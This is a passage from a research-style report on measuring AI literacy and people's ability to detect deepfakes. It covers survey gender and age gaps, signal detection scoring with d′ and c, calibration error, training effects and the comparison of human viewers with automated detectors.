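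When the researchers asked an open question about the benefits of AI, women were six to seven percentage points more likely than men to say they didn't know. Lizotte and Sidman found a similar gap of eight points in American political surveys. In Carnegie California's (2025) survey, more women than men also answered "don't know" to nearly every question about AI, the economy and work.

So women were both more cautious with money and readier to say "don't know" about AI, the two tendencies that create the guessing problem. If they are also readier to answer "don't know" on an AI quiz, their scores will understate what they know.

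It is doubtful that aversion to risk explains why people answer "I don't know". A question about the benefits of AI has no established correct answer, and "I don't know" may have been the most accurate reply in 2023. Many economists would have said the same about AI's effect on jobs. Magistro and colleagues did not give people a quiz, so nobody can check whether those who took the certain $1,000 were the ones who would have left questions unanswered. People also don't lose money for a wrong survey answer, as they do for a bad bet. Girls in the Madrid mathematics contest left more questions blank than boys even when wrong answers carried no penalty, which aversion to risk can't easily explain.

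In an experiment within the survey, Magistro and colleagues described a case in which AI was certain to create jobs, and men and women supported it about equally. Women became more sceptical only when the effect on jobs was uncertain. Their uncertainty was about what AI would do to the economy, whereas people who tick "not sure" on a quiz are unsure of their own knowledge. Someone can have one kind of uncertainty without the other.

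### Which uses of AI the questions are about

The age gap in the Pew quiz probably depends on the examples used. On the question about customer service chatbots, 75% of adults under 30 answered correctly, compared with 45% of those aged 65 and over. On the question about music playlists, the figures were 65% and 39%. These two questions account for well over half of the 0.9-question gap between the age groups, leaving an average gap of six to eleven percentage points on the other four.

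Younger people used streaming services and chat windows on shopping websites more than older people did. Someone who has never had a playlist recommended to them may understand that software can learn people's tastes and still not recognise this as an example. If so, the playlist question has differential item functioning by age. A quiz built around hearing aids, fraud alerts from banks and medical scans might show a smaller age gap, or none. The pattern doesn't prove this, because the playlist question was also the best of the six at separating people who knew a lot about AI from people who knew little, and such questions tend to show larger gaps between any two groups that really differ in knowledge.

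### Changes since 2022

Americans' use of AI has changed a lot since the quiz. In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, reported in Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026), 50% of men and 47% of women said they use chatbots, compared with 39% and 28% in 2024. The 2024 question was worded slightly differently and went only to people who had heard of chatbots, but the gap has clearly narrowed. The same share of men and women, 44%, use ChatGPT. Men are still more likely to use Gemini (29% against 20%) and Copilot (22% against 13%). They also use chatbots more regularly and are more likely to use them for work.

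Self-reported awareness has shifted too. The website New Space Economy summarises a later US survey in which 53% of men and 41% of women said they had heard a lot about AI, a gap of 12 points, down from 20 in 2022. Over the same period the gap between the youngest and oldest adults grew from 14 points to 30, with 62% of under-30s and 32% of people aged 65 and over saying they had heard a lot. If both surveys used the same question, as the website's comparison implies, age has overtaken sex and education as the widest gap in self-reported awareness.

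Whether knowledge has changed in the same way is less clear. More women now use chatbots, but the Kentucky students with more experience of generative AI scored slightly lower than the others on a test of it. Repeating Pew's six questions would not settle the matter either. Five are about spam filters, playlists, fitness trackers, shopping recommendations and security cameras, and the sixth is about recognising that a customer service chatbot uses AI, which most people probably know in 2026.

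## How should skill at detecting deepfakes be scored?

To measure skill at spotting deepfakes, researchers show people real and fake items and ask which are which. The obvious score, the percentage of right answers, depends both on how well people can tell fakes from real items and on which answer they lean towards when they can't tell. A viewer who answers "fake" every time will catch every deepfake without having any skill.

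The overall score of someone who calls every image fake depends on the share of fakes in the test. If half the images are fake, he scores 50%. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, showed people ten fake images and five real ones, so he would score 67% on their test. They sensibly reported accuracy on fake and real images separately. But ranking people, or finding out whether a course worked, also requires a single measure of skill that does not change with a person's tendency to answer "fake" or "real".

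### Hits, false alarms and two formulas

Signal detection theory provides a measure of skill at detecting deepfakes. Calling a fake item fake is a hit, calling it real is a miss, and calling a real item fake is a false alarm.

Chen and Goh (2026), in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, give the counts needed for a worked example. Their 195 participants, aged 21 to 40, each judged four short clips of public figures, two real and two fake, for a total of 780 judgements.

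| | Viewer answered "fake" | Viewer answered "real" |
|---|---|---|
| Fake clips (390) | 282 hits | 108 misses |
| Real clips (390) | 82 false alarms | 308 correctly accepted |

Overall, 76% of the answers were right. The hit rate, H, was 282/390, or 0.72, and the false-alarm rate, F, was 82/390, or 0.21.

The theory assumes that each item gives the viewer an impression of fakeness, which is stronger for some items than for others. The impressions from fakes follow one bell curve and those from real items follow another, further towards the innocent end. The curves overlap because some real clips look odd and some fakes look fine. The viewer settles on a cut-off and answers "fake" to anything beyond it. Sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The response criterion, c, is the distance between the viewer's cut-off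 and the point midway between the centres. The formulas are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. For Chen and Goh's participants, z(H) is 0.59 and z(F) is −0.81. Their d′ is 0.59 + 0.81 = 1.40, and their c is −½ (0.59 − 0.81) = 0.11.

At a d′ of 0, a viewer can't tell fakes from real items. On an even mix of the two, someone with no bias towards either answer would get 69% right at a d′ of 1, 84% at 2 and 93% at 3. A positive c means a bias towards answering "real", so these participants were slightly biased that way. Researchers who count accepting a real item as the hit get the same d′ but the opposite sign for c, which is easy to miss when comparing papers.

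The 1.40 is for the group as a whole, and it may overstate how well participants detect deepfakes. Chen and Goh took their clips from YouTube and similar sites, so some participants may have recognised well-known fakes they had seen before.

Four clips are also far too few to score one person. Someone who gets all four right has an H of 1 and an F of 0, which makes z infinite. *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024) uses a common fix, taking off half an answer, so 27 hits out of 27 become 26.5, a hit rate of 0.981. With two fakes and two real clips, the same fix gives a perfect viewer a d′ of 1.35, lower than the figure for Chen and Goh's whole group.

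Longer tests estimate d′ more precisely, but precision improves slowly as items are added. A viewer whose true d′ is 1.4 could easily score anything from 0.5 to 2.3 on a test with 20 fakes and 20 real items. Guo, Swire-Thompson and Hu (2025), in *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment*, warn that their 40 headlines may be too few for a reliable d′, and point to studies that used 140 and 400 trials.

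### Two viewers with the same d′

Suppose Rosa and Emil both have a d′ of 1.4. Emil thinks calling something a fake is a serious matter, so he does it only when he is fairly sure, and his c is 0.7. Rosa distrusts most of what she sees online, and her c is −0.7.

| | Chen and Goh's participants (c = 0.11) | Emil (c = 0.7) | Rosa (c = −0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes caught | 72% | 50% | 92% |
| Real clips accepted | 79% | 92% | 50% |
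| Right answers, half the clips fake | 76% | 71% | 71% |
| Right answers, 1% of clips fake | 79% | 92% | 50% |
| Picks the fake from a pair | 84% | 84% | 84% |

Rosa would score 42 points higher than Emil on a test made only of fakes and 42 points lower on a test made only of real clips. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke argue in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment* that a measure of how well people spot misinformation can't reveal whether they also reject accurate information. They also object to subtracting people's average rating of false items from their average rating of true ones. In the simplest case of this problem, shown in the table, subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate gives Emil 42 points and Chen and Goh's participants 51, although they are equally skilled.

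The last row describes a test that Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) used alongside the usual kind in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*. Viewers saw a real face and an AI-made face side by side and had to pick the fake. Because exactly one face is always fake, a tendency to trust or suspect images doesn't help. But people who come across a doubtful video online rarely have a real one to compare it with.

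Even d′ depends on a viewer's leaning unless the two bell curves are equally wide. If fakes vary more than real clips, because some are crude and some are excellent, the same viewer's d′ will change when she becomes more suspicious. Researchers can check for this by asking for graded answers, such as "probably fake" and "definitely fake", and calculating H and F at each grade.

In a deepfake test, the tendency to call items fake, measured by c, is like the tendency to guess in a knowledge test. The sensitivity measure d′ accounts for false alarms much as the correction for guessing accounts for wrong answers.

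On an ordinary quiz, wrong answers carry no penalty, so guessing never lowers a score. People who lean towards answering "fake" do better on fakes and worse on real items, so the mix of items determines whether the quiz favours them or people who lean towards "real". Leaving out a "don't know" option doesn't solve this, because people who are unsure must then guess, and they guess according to their leaning.

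### When fakes are rare

Half of Chen and Goh's clips were fake. If only 10 clips in 1,000 were fake and viewers kept the same hit and false-alarm rates, they would catch about seven of the ten fakes but also flag about 208 of the 990 real clips. Only about 3% of the clips they flagged would be fake. The figure would be 6% for Emil and 2% for Rosa.

For half of the clips they flag to be fake, viewers would have to cut their false-alarm rate from 21% to about 0.7% while still catching as many fakes. That would take a d′ of about 3.0, more than twice what the group achieved. Their "real" answers are correct over 99% of the time, but they would be correct 99% of the time if viewers accepted every clip.

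Assuming that the rates stay the same is probably too optimistic, because people in online experiments were worse at detecting deepfakes when fakes were rare.

When fakes are this rare, leaning towards "real" is sensible. A viewer with a d′ of 1.4 who only wanted to be right as often as possible should flag almost nothing. That would be a bad approach for an accounts clerk whose "director" asks for a transfer on a video call, because checking takes one phone call and missing a fake could cost a fortune. The best c depends on how common fakes are and how serious each kind of mistake is, so no test can treat one value of c as correct for everyone.

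### Does the viewer know when she is unsure?

Mistakes do less harm if viewers know which of their answers are shaky. Calibration is how closely people's stated confidence matches how often they are right, and researchers often measure it with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, with more weight for bins that hold more answers:

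ECE = Σ (n / N) × |accuracy − confidence|

Here n is the number of answers in a bin and N is the total. Suppose a viewer gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 70% of them right, and 40 answers with 60% confidence and gets 60% of them right. Her ECE is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12. A perfect ECE is 0, but it doesn't prove skill, because someone who tosses a coin for each clip and always reports 50% confidence will also score close to 0 on a long test.

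Chen and Goh calculated an ECE for each participant, averaging 0.32 for fakes and 0.24 for real videos. Average confidence was almost identical (3.56 and 3.57 on a scale from 1 to 5). They conclude that people's confidence matches their accuracy less closely when they judge deepfakes.

These figures are weak evidence for that, because each person judged only two clips of each kind. Someone who is 75% sure of every answer and right 75% of the time in the long run is perfectly calibrated, but on two clips her accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so her ECE will average between 0.28 and 0.38. When Chen and Goh calculated ECE across all 390 judgements of each kind of clip, it was almost the same for fakes (0.14) and real videos (0.13).

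ECE also ignores direction, so it can't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Chen and Goh do not explain how they converted confidence ratings from 1 to 5 into proportions, and the choice affects whether participants look overconfident. Dividing by five makes average confidence 71%, almost exactly the participants' accuracy on fakes. If 1 means 50% and 5 means 100%, average confidence is 82%, well above their accuracy. Chen, Seo and colleagues avoided this problem in *A Study of Training Strategies on Enhancing Human Detection of AI-Synthesized Faces* by giving participants a slider that ran from 50%, labelled "By Chance", to 100%.

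### Training that only makes people suspicious

A course that lowers people's c without changing their d′ will make them catch more fakes, so it will look successful on a test made only of fakes. This seems to have happened with games that teach players how misinformation works. *Helping people spot misinformation* (Stafford) describes a 2023 reanalysis by Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham, which found that the games made players more sceptical of news in general but no better at telling true stories from false ones. A second study with new data found the same. Adding feedback may fix the problem. *Feedback exercises boost discernment of misinformation for gamified inoculation interventions* (Leder, Schellinger and Maertens, 2024) reports better discernment when players also get feedback.

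Guo and colleagues found the same problem with advice about AI images. They asked 1,012 Americans to rate 20 real headlines with real photographs and 20 false headlines with AI-made images, from 0 (definitely false) to 10 (definitely true). Some participants first read general tips adapted from Facebook, such as to be sceptical and to notice how a story makes them feel. Others first read tips on AI images, such as to look for extra fingers, garbled text, and sharp foregrounds with blurry backgrounds.

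| Group | Average belief in false headlines | Average belief in real headlines | Median d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tips | 4.35 | 4.90 | 0.25 |
| General tips | 3.84 | 4.42 | 0.30 |
| Specific tips | 3.62 | 4.40 | 0.40 |

The general tips lowered belief in false headlines by 0.51 and in real ones by 0.48, and the small rise in d′ could easily be due to chance. The specific tips did help people tell false headlines from real ones, but they also lowered belief in real headlines by 0.50, about two thirds of the drop for false ones.

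Gray and colleagues' results show how far a hit rate can mislead. Ordinary viewers caught 31% of AI-made faces without training, and a separate group caught 51% after about five minutes of training. But the trained group's d′ was −0.07, no better than chance. The untrained group's d′ was −0.49, which means they judged AI-made faces to be real more often than they judged real faces to be real. Their c was 0.34, and the trained group's was close to 0. So the training seems to have removed the tendency to find AI-made faces more real than real ones, along with a bias toward answering "real", without giving ordinary viewers a usable skill. It did help people with exceptional face recognition, whose d′ was 0.74 with training and 0.02 without.

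More often, training changes both skill and suspicion. In Geissler and colleagues' experiment, people who saw annotated examples of AI errors caught 74% of fakes and accepted 80% of real images, compared with 61% and 84% for people who had no training. These averages imply that d′ rose from about 1.28 to 1.49 and that c fell from 0.35 to 0.09. If only c had changed, people would have caught 71% of the fakes, so greater suspicion accounts for roughly nine of the 13 extra percentage points. The same advice without pictures produced a d′ of about 1.44 with a smaller change in c.

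Geissler and colleagues' test was inconclusive on whether their training made people more sceptical of real images. They conclude that the training did not, but for the annotated examples the test could not rule out a nine-point fall in the share of real images that people accept. The gain in detecting fakes was no longer statistically significant two weeks later.

The choice of training examples may explain some of the suspicion. Chen, Seo and colleagues gave 237 people two training sessions. After the first, participants caught 71% of AI-made faces, up from 52%, but accepted 59% of real ones, down from 64%. After the second, acceptance of real faces fell again, from 59% to 54%, in the group whose training had shown only flawed AI-made faces. It fell by about a point in the other two groups, which had seen real faces too. The extra drop was not statistically significant, but it makes sense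 that people who practise only on fakes would mistake more real faces for fakes.

The best evidence that training can improve skill comes from Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images*. They tested 32 US government analysts on 40 images before a half-hour talk and 40 after it. The talk pointed out errors in AI-made images and showed a few real photographs with harmless flaws. The analysts' d′ rose by 0.36, while their c shifted towards "fake" by only 0.12, which could be chance.

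The paper's headline figures, a rise in accuracy of nine points overall and 14 on real images, are less reliable. They come from a regression term that compares analysts who saw the two sets of images in opposite orders. Both groups had the training, so the term mostly reflects which set was easier. Averaging the two orders gives a gain of five or six points overall, with about eight on AI-made images and three on real ones. Nobody took the test twice without the training in between, so some of that gain may come from practice.

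## How well do people detect deepfakes, and do they know how well?

In most recent experiments, people judge between 60% and 80% of videos correctly, where guessing would give 50%. They do worse on still pictures of faces, and researchers have tested voices too rarely to give a firm figure. A group can predict its average score fairly well, but the individuals who expect to do best do only slightly better than the rest.

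### Accuracy by medium

Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025), in *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, reviewed 40 studies that had appeared by December 2023. When researchers simply asked people whether each item was real or fake, average accuracy ranged from 57.6%, in a 2021 experiment by Köbis and colleagues, to 75.4%. These figures are now dated, because the review excluded wholly invented people and covered only face swaps, altered lip movements, blends of two faces and imitated voices, all made with tools that are at least three years old.

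Newer generators can produce a whole scene from a written description (text-to-video) or a single picture (image-to-video). In *Sure Enough to Share*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed 973 American adults 18 silent clips each of everyday scenes, half of them made by the commercial generators Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. Participants got 62.5% right, with an average d′ of 0.66. In the *Synthetic Realities* experiment (Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim, 2026), 87 participants got 60% right.

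In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) tested an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, on five-second silent clips of one person speaking. The fakes came from seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. Viewers accepted 76.0% of the real clips as real and caught 52.6% of the fakes. The paper describes the detection rate for fakes as near chance, but viewers who could see no difference would have called only 24% of the fakes "fake", the same rate as for real clips. Accuracy averaged over real and fake clips was about 64%, and the group's d′ was about 0.8, which is poor but better than guessing.

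People detect deepfakes better when only a face has changed. In *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026), 100 people judged manipulated YouTube footage and got 74.3% right. Another 100 judged phone recordings of volunteers doing everyday things at home, such as drinking coffee, and got 78.4% right. The researchers made the fakes among these recordings with publicly available face-swapping tools, to imitate what an amateur could do.

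| Study | Clips | Viewers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarfraz and colleagues | AI-made scenes | 87 | 60% |
| Xue and colleagues | AI-made everyday scenes | 973 | 62.5% |
| Shykula and colleagues | AI-made speakers, 2025–26 generators | About 118 | 64% |
| Shykula and colleagues | Manipulated faces, two older collections | The same people | 71% and 75% |
| Postiglione and colleagues | Manipulated faces, YouTube | 100 | 74.3% |
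| Postiglione and colleagues | Swapped faces, home recordings | 100 | 78.4% |

The University of Florida's *Machines spot deepfake pictures better than humans* describes a study, published in January 2026, in which thousands of participants did no better than chance on photographs of faces but judged about two thirds of videos correctly. Brian Cahill, one of the researchers, suggests that videos contain more cues, which is plausible because a moving face can show more kinds of errors than a still one. However, the pictures and the videos were different fakes, so differences in quality may explain part of the gap.

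The untrained participants in Geissler and colleagues' experiment did well above chance on pictures of other subjects. But *Can You Trust What You See* (2026), a paper on synthetic legal evidence, cites work on landscapes, buildings and interiors in which detection fell substantially for images from more advanced generators.

Few studies test how well people detect fake audio alone. Only one of the 30 papers reviewed by Somoray and colleagues used audio clips exclusively, though at least two others compared audio clips with video. *Unmasking Illusions* (Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues, 2024) reports that listeners in a study by Mai and colleagues (2023) caught 73% of fake speech in English and Mandarin. That figure is a poor measure of skill without the rate at which listeners mistook real speech for fake, and the voices predate the generators of 2025 and 2026. In a survey of about 3,000 people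 in three countries, participants often performed at or below chance on audio, images and text. Hashmi and colleagues also report that participants who called a video fake tended to blame the picture even when the manipulation was in the sound.

### Why the results differ

Detection rates vary widely between generators. In the experiment by Shykula and colleagues, viewers caught 77% of fakes from one generator and 25% from another. Whether a clip was generated from text or from an image does not reliably predict how hard it is to detect. Sarfraz and colleagues found image-to-video clips the easiest to spot (79%) and text-to-video clips the hardest (43%), but Shykula and colleagues found nearly the reverse for two of the three generators they tested with both methods. They started each image-to-video clip from the first frame of a real video, so viewers saw a real speaker in a real room before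 any generation errors could appear.

Accuracy also depends on the footage. On the YouTube clips, it rose from about 67% when the face was small to 87% when it was large. A better forgery has fewer flaws, but a sharper recording makes any remaining flaws easier to see. In one study reviewed by Somoray and colleagues, accuracy was 67% on high-quality video and 59% on low-quality video.

Two experiments with fakes from the same collection show how much the set-up can change a score. Nas and de Kleijn (2024), in *Conspiracy thinking and social media use*, showed 130 people at Leiden University, mostly students, silent clips of celebrities from Celeb-DF, a 2020 collection. The participants caught 79% of the fakes. Shykula and colleagues also showed their volunteers a few fakes from Celeb-DF, and the volunteers caught them 48% of the time (40 out of 84).

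Part of the reason may be that the Leiden clips were longer, averaging 13 seconds while the others lasted five. The Leiden test also gave viewers a clue they wouldn't have outside a test. For each celebrity, the researchers used one real clip and usually two fakes made from it. A viewer who noticed the same scene with three different faces could work out that at least two were fake.

About two thirds of the Leiden clips were fake, so a participant who answered "fake" every time would have scored 66%. Most other experiments use equal numbers of real and fake clips, and often tell participants so. This removes the hardest part of detecting deepfakes outside the laboratory, where nobody warns people that a video may be fake. Somoray and colleagues found that when researchers did not mention manipulation and only asked viewers what they had noticed, detection ranged from 0% to 83.5%. In one such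 study, viewers remarked on flaws in 83% of crude face swaps but only 44% of good ones.

Studies also differ in test format and scoring. One study found 75.4% accuracy when viewers saw the real and fake versions side by side and 69.9% when they saw one at a time. Signal detection theory predicts that an unbiased viewer who gets 70% on single items will get about 77% on pairs, so the format alone could produce that gap. In another experiment, participants stated how sure they were and earned that percentage as their score when they were right. A participant who judged every clip correctly but was never more than 60% sure would score at most 60%. An audio study excluded "no idea" answers, 14% of the total, and gave half marks for "rather real" or "rather fake". Excluding "no idea" answers raises the scores of people who skip hard questions, as excluding "don't know" answers does in a knowledge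 test.

### People and detection software

Postiglione and colleagues also ran 95 automated detectors on their clips. The average detector got 61.0% right on the YouTube footage and 53.7% on the home recordings, well below the average person. The software in the Florida study was up to 97% accurate on photographs but no better than chance on videos. Yet the five programs that Hashmi and colleagues tested in 2024 scored between 87.5% and 97.5% on 40 videos, while people averaged 65.6%.

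The most likely explanation is that the programs had different training data. The programs in the 2024 study had learned from other clips in the same collection as the test. Shykula and colleagues tested detectors that had trained only on an older collection of manipulated faces. One of them ranked a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip 94% of the time on one set of face manipulations, but only 50% of the time on the new generated videos. When they retrained another detector on clips from a single new generator, it scored at least 93% by the same measure on three of the four commercial generators. Whether people or machines do better therefore depends on the detector and the videos.

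Pooling people's judgements helps more than most training does. Each clip in the comparison by Postiglione and colleagues had about six human ratings. Combining these ratings, with more weight given to people who did well on other clips, raised accuracy to 89% on the YouTube footage and 93% on the home recordings.

### A second look at the same clips

In *Fooling the Mind Twice*, Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) had 110 people judge 40 videos, told them the right answer after each one, and then had them judge the same videos again in a new order. They did this first with celebrity clips and then with clips from the Deepfake Detection Challenge (DFDC), a 2020 collection. The celebrity figures exactly match those in the group's 2024 paper, so both papers report the same experiment on those clips.

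After participants had seen the answers, their accuracy rose only from 63.3% to 68.0% on the celebrity clips and from 59.5% to 68.2% on the DFDC clips. On the celebrity clips, they corrected 44% of their earlier mistakes but misjudged 18% of the clips they had first judged correctly.

Nearly all the improvement came from catching more fakes, while false alarms hardly changed. The researchers say they can't separate skill from suspicion, but their average rates allow a rough estimate. On the celebrity clips, d′, which measures the ability to tell real from fake, rose from about 0.7 to 0.95, and c, which measures the tendency to answer "real", fell from 0.33 to 0.19. On the DFDC clips, d′ rose from about 0.5 to 0.96. Some of the improvement probably came from remembering particular clips, and nobody tested whether it carried over to new ones.

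### Confidence and accuracy

After judging the 40 celebrity clips twice, participants in the 2024 study rated their confidence in their answers at 77.6% on average, 12 points above their accuracy. Other experiments found smaller gaps or none.

| Study | What people reported | Average report | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashmi and colleagues, celebrity clips | Overall confidence, at the end | 77.6% | 65.6% |
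| Hashmi and colleagues, DFDC clips | Overall confidence, at the end | 76.7% | 63.8% |
| Xue and colleagues | Number of right answers they expected | 62% | 62.5% |
| Xue and colleagues | Certainty about each clip | 64% | 62.5% |
| Postiglione and colleagues, YouTube | Certainty about each clip | 84% | 74% |
| Postiglione and colleagues, home recordings | Certainty about each clip | 87% | 78% |

The wording of the question probably explains much of the difference between the two results. Hashmi and colleagues' participants had watched their points add up for half an hour, so they probably didn't think they had got 78% right. They may have taken "confidence" to mean how comfortable they felt with their answers. Xue and colleagues asked participants how many clips they had judged correctly, and the average answer was almost exactly right.

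Even when people's estimates of their own scores are correct on average, individual estimates can be far off. The spreads in Xue and colleagues' figures imply a correlation of only about 0.14 between the number of clips people expected to get right and the number they got right. Because the test had only 18 clips, luck probably accounts for about two thirds of the variation in scores. Allowing for that would raise the correlation to perhaps 0.25, still in the range that researchers found for AI literacy.

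Other comparisons across people also found mostly weak correlations between confidence and accuracy. Postiglione and colleagues asked participants beforehand how confident they were in their ability to detect deepfakes, and their confidence had correlations of −0.02 and 0.06 with their accuracy. In the 2026 study by Hashmi and colleagues, the correlation was 0.36 for the celebrity clips and 0.09 for the DFDC clips. The correlation for the celebrity clips is higher than those for predictions, perhaps because participants rated themselves after seeing their results. The correlation for the DFDC clips is no higher than those for predictions and was not statistically significant.

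People are better at telling which of their answers are more likely to be wrong than at judging their overall ability. On the YouTube clips, average certainty was 87% for right answers and 74% for wrong ones. On the home recordings, it was 90% and 77%. These averages pool everyone's answers, so they mix differences between people with differences within each person. But since general confidence hardly predicted accuracy, most of the gap probably comes from people being less sure about the particular clips they got wrong.

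Participants were overconfident when they answered "real" and underconfident when they answered "fake". This makes sense because a warped ear is evidence of a fake, but a viewer who spots no flaw may have missed one. A manager who wants staff to double-check doubtful videos should therefore worry most about the videos staff are certain are real.

Postiglione and colleagues also report a Dunning–Kruger effect, but their measure subtracts accuracy from confidence, which can produce the pattern even from random numbers. The automated detectors, which have no opinion of their own ability, showed the same pattern. The measure also rescales confidence so that 50% becomes 0% and 100% stays at 100%. Someone who is 75% sure and right 75% of the time would count as underconfident by 25 points.

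Xue and colleagues' participants placed themselves, on average, at the 63rd percentile among American adults, which is 13 points too high if they were typical. But they came from an online research panel and may well be better at judging videos than the average adult. Their certainty closely matched their accuracy, but this may understate their overconfidence. The certainty scale ran from 0% to 100%, although someone guessing between two answers can expect to be right half the time. If some people used 10% to mean "I'm guessing", participants would look less overconfident on average than they were.

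Overconfidence might affect what people do. In the same study, people whose certainty most exceeded their accuracy were more willing to share the videos and more inclined to call them human-made. The study measured intentions to share, not actual sharing, and it can't show that the overconfidence came first.

### Who is confident, and who is right?

According to Ipsos' *Men are more confident in their ability to spot fake news*, a poll apparently from 2024, 50% of American men were confident they could recognise AI-made content, compared with 34% of women. (The text says "34% people", evidently a slip for "34% of women".) Ipsos did not test respondents' ability, so the poll can't show whether the men were overconfident or the women underconfident.

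The tests have found no gap between men and women close to 16 points. Somoray and colleagues' review found no effect of sex on detection. In the comparison with detectors, women did slightly worse than men on one set of clips and slightly better on the other, and neither difference was statistically significant. The Leiden study also found no difference, but with 110 women and 16 men it could have missed a moderate one.

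The exception is the 2024 audiovisual study, where men averaged 66.9% over the two viewings and women 64.3%. With 55 people in each group and a standard deviation of 12.6 points in individual scores, a gap that large would arise by chance more than one time in four. Hashmi and colleagues call it significant, but they may have treated 8,800 answers from 110 people as if they were independent. On present evidence, men are more confident than women that they can spot deepfakes, but about equally good at it.

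The role of age is harder to judge because several samples leave out older people. The Leiden participants were about 20 years old on average. In the 2024 audiovisual study, nobody was over 50, and people aged 41 to 50 scored lowest. Somoray and colleagues found one study in which older people did worse and three that showed no relationship with age. Postiglione and colleagues also found no relationship. Xue and colleagues, who used quotas to match the age profile of American adults, report that overconfidence increases with age. That could mean that older people are more confident, less accurate, or both.

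Technical background seems to make little difference. In the 2024 study, self-described beginners and experts in information technology did about equally well. Postiglione and colleagues found no effect of being "tech savvy", using social media often, or having seen deepfakes before. More educated participants did slightly worse on the home recordings but not on the YouTube clips, so that result may be due to chance.

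However, these studies mostly asked people to rate their own technical skill. If those ratings are as loosely tied to real skill as ratings of AI literacy are, they would not predict how well people detect deepfakes, even if technical skill helped. The University of Florida study found that people with better internet skills and stronger analytical thinking were better at spotting fake videos. In the Leiden study, people who spent more time on social media also did better (a correlation of 0.29), as did people more inclined to believe in conspiracies (0.21), perhaps because they are more suspicious.

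The same problem complicates one of Xue and colleagues' findings. People who rated their AI literacy higher were more overconfident by all three of the study's measures. But the rating consisted of three statements about detecting AI content, so it was nearly the same question as "how many will you get right?" We would expect people who agreed that they were good at spotting AI to predict high scores too. The result does suggest that their actual scores did not rise to match those predictions.

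### How quickly does test material go out of date?

The best evidence that newer deepfakes are harder to detect comes from Shykula and colleagues, because the same people judged old and new fakes in one session. Participants caught 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in two older collections of manipulated faces, but 52.6% of those from newer generators. They accepted about three quarters of the real clips in each set, so they were not more inclined to call clips real. Their d′, a measure of how well they could tell real from fake, fell from about 1.35 and 1.1 to 0.8.

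A test's date alone does not show how hard it is. Viewers caught 77% of the fakes from Grok Imagine 1.0, released in January 2026, which had the highest quality rating of the seven generators on a public leaderboard. They caught only 34% of the image-to-video clips from Wan 2.2, released six months earlier. Each figure rests on about 130 answers, so it could be off by about eight points, much less than the gap between them.

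Old deepfakes also remain hard to detect. In *Spotting fakes*, Holmes, Somoray and colleagues (2025) tested 391 people online on clips from the 2020 DFDC collection, and participants were 61% accurate. Accuracy was 60.7% in an earlier experiment with the same clips, and 59.5% when Hashmi and colleagues' participants first viewed other clips from that collection. Written tips made no difference to accuracy in Holmes and colleagues' experiment, although people who read them paid more attention to skin texture and facial movements.

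A deepfake detection score becomes a poorer guide to how well people detect current fakes as the fakes they meet change. A viewer can score 80% on face swaps by looking for a blurred edge around the face, but a fully generated video has no such edge. It is unclear whether the people who are best at spotting face swaps are also best at spotting generated scenes. Hashmi and colleagues gave the same 110 people two collections but do not report whether those who did well on one did well on the other. Shykula and colleagues showed each person only five fakes from each collection, too few to tell.

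The newest clips in these experiments date from about March 2026, and by then viewers could barely tell one generator's clips from real ones. They called 25% of the image-to-video clips from LTX 2.3 fake, compared with 24% of the real clips. Some automated detectors could still tell them apart fairly well. A test made from such clips would no longer measure human skill, and the people who caught the most fakes would just be those who answered "fake" most often.

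## What would a sound measure of AI literacy look like?

A sound measure of AI literacy would mostly test people instead of asking them to rate themselves, and it would record how sure they are of each answer. Every other design choice involves trade-offs, and the best choice depends on what the scores are for. A ministry comparing regions can use a test too short to judge any one person, but an employer deciding whom to train needs a longer one.

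### What to test, and how

The framework that the European Commission and the OECD presented in 2026 contains 19 competences, according to Digital Watch's *EU and OECD launch AI literacy framework for schools*. A ten-minute survey could cover perhaps four of them.

Test-writers tend to cover the topics that are easiest to write questions about. Markus and colleagues began developing AICOS with 282 questions from earlier tests and online courses, and kept only those that were multiple-choice or that they could convert to that format. Of the 107 questions left after the first round of cuts, 28 were about understanding AI and ten were about recognising it.

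For the general public, a measure should give more room than that approach does to judging an AI system's output and checking sources, because those skills protect people from a false story or a wrong dose of medicine. It should still include concept questions, because beliefs about how AI works can affect how people use it. Someone who thinks a chatbot copies its answers from a checked encyclopedia, for example, has little reason to verify them. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) studies such beliefs by reanalysing a survey of 2,301 American adults.

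A multiple-choice question takes under a minute, and a computer can mark it. Performance tasks take longer and require purpose-built software, and a person may fail because the software confused them. Since scores also depend on which task a person gets, survey designers should write a pool of tasks and give each respondent one at random. The national average is then based on many tasks, though individual scores are not reliable enough to report.

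A cheaper compromise is to show people a chatbot's answer and ask which of four claims in it is false. This takes some judgement and is easy to mark. But test-takers then know that the answer contains an error, a warning that people using a chatbot at home don't get.

### "Don't know" and the number of options

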